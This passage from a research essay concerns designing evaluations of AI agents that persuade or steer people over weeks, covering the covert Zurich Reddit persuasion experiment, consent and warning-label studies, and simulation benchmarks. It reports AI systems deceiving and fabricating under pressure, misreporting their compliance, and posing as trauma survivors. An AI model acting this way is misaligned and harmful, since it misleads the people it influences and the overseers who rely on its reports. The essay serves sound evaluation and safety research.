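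The scaffold needs the same care, because an agent that writes its own notes, and perhaps edits its own instructions, changes slightly every day. Daily copies of its files would let the researchers check whether a failure in week five began with a bad summary in week two. The copies would also let them rerun the trial with a newer model and an otherwise identical setup, which is the only way to measure progress without other changes affecting the result.

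### What existing evaluations cover

Gausen divides current evaluations of AI influence into five kinds, which broadly become more complex and expensive down the list:

| Evaluation | What it involves | What it could show about the park agent |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal benchmarks | Checking whether a model declines to influence people in forbidden ways | Whether it would accept the job |
| Automated conversations | Letting the model talk with a simulated user | Which tactics it tries |
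| Red teaming | Having experts try to provoke bad behaviour | How bad its messages can get |
| Usage monitoring | Analysing conversations after release | Whether people already use it this way |
| Randomised human trials | Assigning real people to the AI or a comparison | Whether it changes what people do |

Automated conversations and refusal benchmarks are the most common tests because developers can run them regularly, but they measure the model's behaviour rather than its effects on people. For those effects, Gausen's team at the AI Security Institute considers randomised trials the gold standard. The park trial would be a randomised trial that runs for longer and gives the AI a goal. The institute has already tried these two features separately, in a month-long trial where the AI had no goal for people's conduct and in petition trials where it had a goal but only a few minutes to pursue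 it.

Google DeepMind's protocol is the most complete that a leading developer has described in detail, and the company has released the materials for others to use. But the protocol covers only one sitting, and it stops participants from leaving the browser window so that they can't find out the charities are invented. A park volunteer can look things up, ask a neighbour or sleep on it, and the agent's influence has to last despite all three. King wrote in March 2026 that the company would next study how agents' abilities, along with sound, images and video, affect manipulation.

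The simulated influence campaigns in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 are closer in length to a multi-week test, but their outcomes don't affect any real person.

By contrast, OpenAI downgraded persuasion in its safety framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) quotes Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, who called the change a mistake given how persuasive models were becoming. An unnamed safety researcher told the magazine that the company could reasonably rely on its terms of service instead, partly because persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release. This concern partly applies to a multi-week test, because a trial with six weeks of contact and six of follow-up won't fit into the last two weeks before a launch. But the trial could run on a model that is already public and still inform decisions about the next one.

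Even a clear result would be hard to judge against existing rules, because they are about harm. The manipulation threshold in Google's framework, which is still exploratory, concerns misuse that could lead to severe harm. Akbulut and colleagues explain that the European Union's AI Act and its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models also define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcome. The Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only if these practices cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

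An agent that honestly persuades people to pick up litter falls far short of either standard, however well it does. The trial would measure an ability that could serve a harmful goal, and someone would then have to judge how far that ability carries over to harmful uses. Google's threshold doesn't help much with that judgement, since it doesn't specify what attendance rate or effect size would count as reaching it. A company that ran the park trial would need to decide beforehand whether attendance of 30% against 18% is a reason to act.

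## Testing on real people and on simulated ones

Volunteers who know exactly what an agent wants may resist it, or go along to please the researchers. People who don't know they are being studied will behave more naturally, but they haven't agreed to take part, so a steering trial becomes harder to justify the more closely it resembles ordinary life. Researchers can avoid this problem by having language models play the volunteers, but only if models respond to influence roughly as people do.

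### The secret experiment on Reddit

In a 2025 draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*, researchers at the University of Zurich object that many persuasion studies rely on paid participants who know they are being observed. To test persuasion in a more realistic setting, they posted AI-written comments from November 2024 to March 2025 on Change My View, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. Neither the users nor the moderators knew about the experiment.

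For each post, the system wrote 16 replies, had a language model pick the best, and posted it after a delay. Generic replies earned a delta 17% of the time, compared with about 3% for human comments. Other replies were tailored to the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had inferred from past posts. These earned a delta 18% of the time. That small gain fits the other evidence that tailoring adds little to a strong generic message.

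The AI's lead over humans is less certain. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* criticises the lack of controls for bots, trolls and deleted posts. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but dropped those that later disappeared, leaving 478. The third group, which used a model trained on the forum's past successes, scored 9%. If the three groups were equal in size, about 70 of the 478 comments earned a delta, or about 15%. If none of the dropped posts would have produced one, the AI's overall rate falls to under 7%. That is still more than twice the human rate, but the human comments presumably include many careless ones, while the AI posted the best of 16 candidate comments.

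The moderators learned of the experiment in March 2025 and told users in April, in a post that AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces. The moderators said they would have refused permission. They objected that AI accounts had posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others, and that the researchers had switched from the approved values-based arguments to personalised ones without consulting the ethics commission again. Jaidka and Ahmed later found in *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) that 43% of 1,532 released comments claimed a personal identity or experience. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the information scientist Casey Fiesler calling the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen".

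The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules. They argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that users had come looking for counterarguments, and that the subject was important enough to justify the breach. They said they had read every comment to make sure it wasn't harmful. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but called the risks minimal. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The team decided not to publish.

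The argument about realism is a fair criticism of paid trials, but it doesn't justify keeping the experiment from the moderators. The researchers could have asked them without alerting other users. The case also shows that reading every message offers little protection without a written standard of harm, since the reviewers approved a comment in which an AI account claimed to be a survivor of statutory rape.

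In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst explains when she would consider research without consent. The risk should be no greater than in daily life, no other method should be able to answer the question, and the knowledge should be worth the intrusion. Researchers must also get permission from whoever is responsible for the community, tell people about the study as soon as possible, and let them withdraw their data. A secret park trial would be hard to defend under these conditions, because researchers could instead ask people to agree in advance to some influence without saying what it will be.

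### What a warning changes

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, measured how warnings affect a chatbot's persuasiveness. They had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Without a notice, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, it rose by 13.1. A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim. In that group, support rose by only 6.3 points.

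The label probably failed because it told people nothing new. In every group, at least 98% knew they had been talking to an AI. Researchers can therefore tell park volunteers that an AI will write to them without losing much realism, unless the test is about an AI that pretends to be human. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) recommends disclosing the AI in the consent form, and notes that researchers who withhold this information need explicit approval from an ethics committee.

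Revealing the agent's full instructions would make its effect harder to detect. If that also halved the effect on attendance, the trial would need almost four times as many people. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured opinions, which have predicted action poorly in other trials. They also required everyone to chat for at least two rounds, whereas a warned volunteer could ignore the agent. On the other hand, they point out that a warning may have less effect as people get used to it, which could easily happen over six weeks.

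A vaguer warning may have less effect. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment, with 2,610 people, on labels warning that an AI tends to flatter and agree with its users. The labels changed how people saw the AI but didn't make them less susceptible to it. People seem to resist more when they know what a particular system is trying to get them to believe. If so, telling volunteers only that someone may try to influence them would keep a steering trial fairly realistic. But the two experiments involved different kinds of influence, so researchers should test this by giving some volunteers the general notice and telling others the agent's exact goal.

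### Consent to influence that nobody has named

For the park trial, people could agree to three months in which an AI may encourage them to change an everyday habit, without knowing which habit or what methods the AI would use. Shen and colleagues used a similar approach, which they call authorised deception, in their study of chatbots with hidden aims. Participants consented to the procedures, the researchers avoided extreme or illegal subjects, and everyone learned about the hidden aim at the end of the session.

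Advance consent works less well when the correction comes months later. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the consent form warned that information might be inaccurate, and people exposed to false claims received a correction before they left. In a long trial, a park volunteer could act on a false claim for weeks before anyone corrected it. The agent should therefore be allowed to withhold its goal but not to lie. Banning lies may not weaken the test much, since telling an AI to manipulate people didn't reliably make it more effective in the trials by Akbulut and colleagues.

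People also can't weigh a risk that nobody has described. The consent form can help by listing what the agent will never do, such as ask for money, give medical advice, start a romance or tell someone to keep a secret. Even with this list, people who accept unspecified influence may be more trusting than those who refuse, so the participants may not be typical. Researchers should at least report how many people refused.

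A volunteer also cannot consent for anyone else. If the agent gets a volunteer to bring a sister-in-law, she becomes part of the experiment too. The Reddit moderators made the wider point that "community-level experiments impact communities, not just individuals". For the park, this means getting permission from the people who run the clean-ups and telling newcomers about the study when they arrive.

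Screening should exclude children and people in a mental health crisis, given what families have alleged about weeks of contact with chatbots. Researchers would then learn little about the people most at risk, but they should accept that limitation. Somebody outside the research team should read a daily sample of messages and every message that software flags. Chats in the seven-day texting study were also monitored for distress, but a longer trial also requires watching for slower changes, such as a volunteer withdrawing from friends.

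The researchers should write the stopping rules before the trial starts. The agent should stop writing to anyone who asks it to, becomes distressed, or neglects work or family for the clean-ups. One serious injury linked to its messages should pause the whole trial. Even if none of 195 volunteers came to serious harm, that would be weak evidence of safety, because the true rate of serious harm could plausibly be as high as 1.5%.

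When the researchers reveal what the agent was doing, they should let people withdraw their data. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) describes a debriefing that told participants whether their persuader was a human or an AI and gave them the correct answers to the questions. People may also miss the agent after six weeks, as some participants did in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, so someone should check on them again a few weeks later.

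### A model in the supervisor's chair

Simulation avoids most of these problems. *LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; presented at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference) uses it to study how models deceive during long projects. One model, the performer, works through 14 linked consulting tasks for a start-up, from estimating the market to planning a launch. Another plays a supervisor who gives feedback, remembers earlier work and keeps scores for trust, satisfaction and comfort. The performer gets up to three attempts at each task. Unexpected events, such as investors threatening to withdraw unless a report arrives in two weeks, put it under pressure. Afterwards, a separate model reads the whole history and marks any deception.

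The researchers ran 11 models 20 times each. The share of exchanges with deception ranged from 21% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79% for a version of DeepSeek V3, and most of the deception was fabrication. In a closer test of two models, deception generally rose with pressure, although GPT-4o became more honest at the highest level. Some deception built up gradually. After repeated warnings about its citations, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed to have learned the rule but kept breaking it.

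Reading the whole history revealed 7.1% more cases of deception than checking only the step after each event. The park agent might similarly forget to book a lift in week two and invent an excuse in week three. A reviewer who saw only the week-three message might find nothing wrong with it. Simulation is well suited to finding such failures because no real person is left without a lift.

The simulation provides much less evidence about how people would respond. The simulated supervisor ended up with less trust in models that deceived more, whereas people in the trials against expert persuaders could hardly tell an accurate partner from an inaccurate one. The supervisor may be better than people at noticing deception, or it may just have distrusted models that did poor work. In either case, a simulation like this could underestimate how long a dishonest agent would keep a volunteer's trust.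 The supervisor also can't quit, and the performer was trying to satisfy it rather than steer it toward a new goal.

### How well models imitate a change of mind

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared real people with simulated versions of them in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 UK participants for their views on three topics, such as a universal basic income, before and after the participants read three Reddit comments on each. Six models then played each participant, using that person's demographic details and personality scores.

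When given a participant's starting view, five of the six models showed no overall bias in either direction. They were still wrong about individuals, by an average of 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale. Without the real starting view, all six failed, and the personal details did not consistently help. Pohl and colleagues warn that errors can compound in longer simulations, because each round starts from the views the models produced in the last one. A six-week simulation of a volunteer would face the same problem.

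The models also changed their views more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. This could badly distort a forecast of who will act. Suppose, in an invented example, that volunteers need to gain 30 points of enthusiasm before coming to the park. Each week, each real volunteer has a 10% chance of gaining 30 points at once, while each simulated one always gains 3. After six weeks, both groups have gained 18 points on average, but about 47% of the real volunteers have reached 30 and none of the simulated ones have. If volunteers needed only 15 points, every simulated one would come, but still only about 47% of the real ones.

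Shen and colleagues found that some models overestimate how much people's beliefs change, while others underestimate it. People's beliefs rose by 3.3 points on average. Without personal details, GPT-4o predicted a rise of 2 points and Llama 3.1 predicted 6.1. All four models were worst at predicting changes when the chatbot had personal information and a beneficial aim, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.34. This is a particular problem for steering research, which has to use harmless goals.

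Better simulated people may be possible. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that ordinary models playing the target of persuasion scored 64 for human-likeness, against 80 for a human reference. A version that kept a separate numerical record of the simulated person's beliefs and updated it after each message scored 81. This is encouraging for single conversations but doesn't show that the method would work across weeks.

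Researchers can also test simulated people against existing records without experimenting on anyone. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) does this with old discussions from Change My View, where users awarded deltas to the arguments that changed their minds. But all of these tests concern beliefs, and a model could predict exactly how much a volunteer cares about litter and still be wrong about whether they will turn up to collect it on a rainy Saturday.

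### Whether one setting predicts another

Even a realistic simulation of one task may be poor evidence of how a model behaves in another. In the study by Zaman and colleagues, presented at a 2026 ICML workshop, the six models' rankings for manipulation barely carried over between tasks. For example, the model that manipulated most in debates manipulated least when selling.

The study's other results better show what does carry over. Across six simulated environments and 13,590 scenarios, the researchers varied the model's instructions, its reward and how much manipulation would help it. How much manipulation would help mattered most when a model could succeed by distorting facts, as in selling a car, while its instructions and reward mattered more when it could misrepresent its own actions, as in bargaining. The researchers used this pattern to make three predictions about a new inbox-sorting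 task, and all three held.

For the park, it would make sense to test separately whether the agent invents facts ("twenty people are coming") and whether it makes promises it won't keep ("I'll book you a lift"). The test should also use the instructions the agent will have in practice. In the bargaining task, all six models stopped lying when their instructions explicitly banned manipulation, so a test with that ban would be little help in predicting how the agent behaves when an operator leaves it out.

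### From simulation to long trials

Researchers can combine the methods by starting with simulations, checking the results in short trials with real people, and ending with a few long trials.

| Stage | What the researchers do | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Run the agent for six simulated weeks with hundreds of volunteers played by models | The agent can fail in the ways they observed |
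| Short human trials | Record the simulation's forecasts, then give consenting people one or two weeks of contact and one request | How often people carry out a first act, and how wrong the forecasts were |
| Long human trials | Run the agent for six weeks against comparison groups | How far this agent can steer people like these toward this goal, given what they knew about the study |

The simulated volunteers should include some who refuse, contradict themselves or stop replying. At least two models should play them, since one may be too easy to persuade and another too hard. An agent that pesters simulated people after they say no isn't ready for real ones, and even one that treats them well needs close monitoring, because real people will do things nobody thought to simulate.

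The short trials show whether the simulation is useful. Its forecasts should at least be more accurate than a simple guess, such as assuming that everyone will respond at the average rate. If they are, researchers can use the simulation to choose between versions of the agent for a similar goal and similar people. They can't use it to replace the long trials, because a week of contact doesn't show whether people will still be coming in the sixth week.

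A failed long trial is weak evidence of what the model could do unless it had a strong scaffold. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can steer people. A capable model would pass the trial 30% of the time with a weak scaffold and 90% of the time with a strong one. An incapable model would pass by luck 5% of the time with either. A failure with the weak scaffold should lower the researcher's estimate only to 42%, while a failure with the strong one should lower it to about 10%.

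A strong scaffold for the park agent should include memory, attendance records and a way to repair mistakes. It should also let the model write several messages and choose the best, as the Zurich system did. The developers should put about as much effort into improving the scaffold as a determined operator would, and finish before the long trial begins. They also have to check that the model isn't refusing the task, as the ordinary version of Claude Opus 5 did in Anthropic's simulated influence campaigns. A stronger agent poses more risk to the volunteers, so the developers should test each major improvement in simulation and a short trial before anyone spends six weeks with it.
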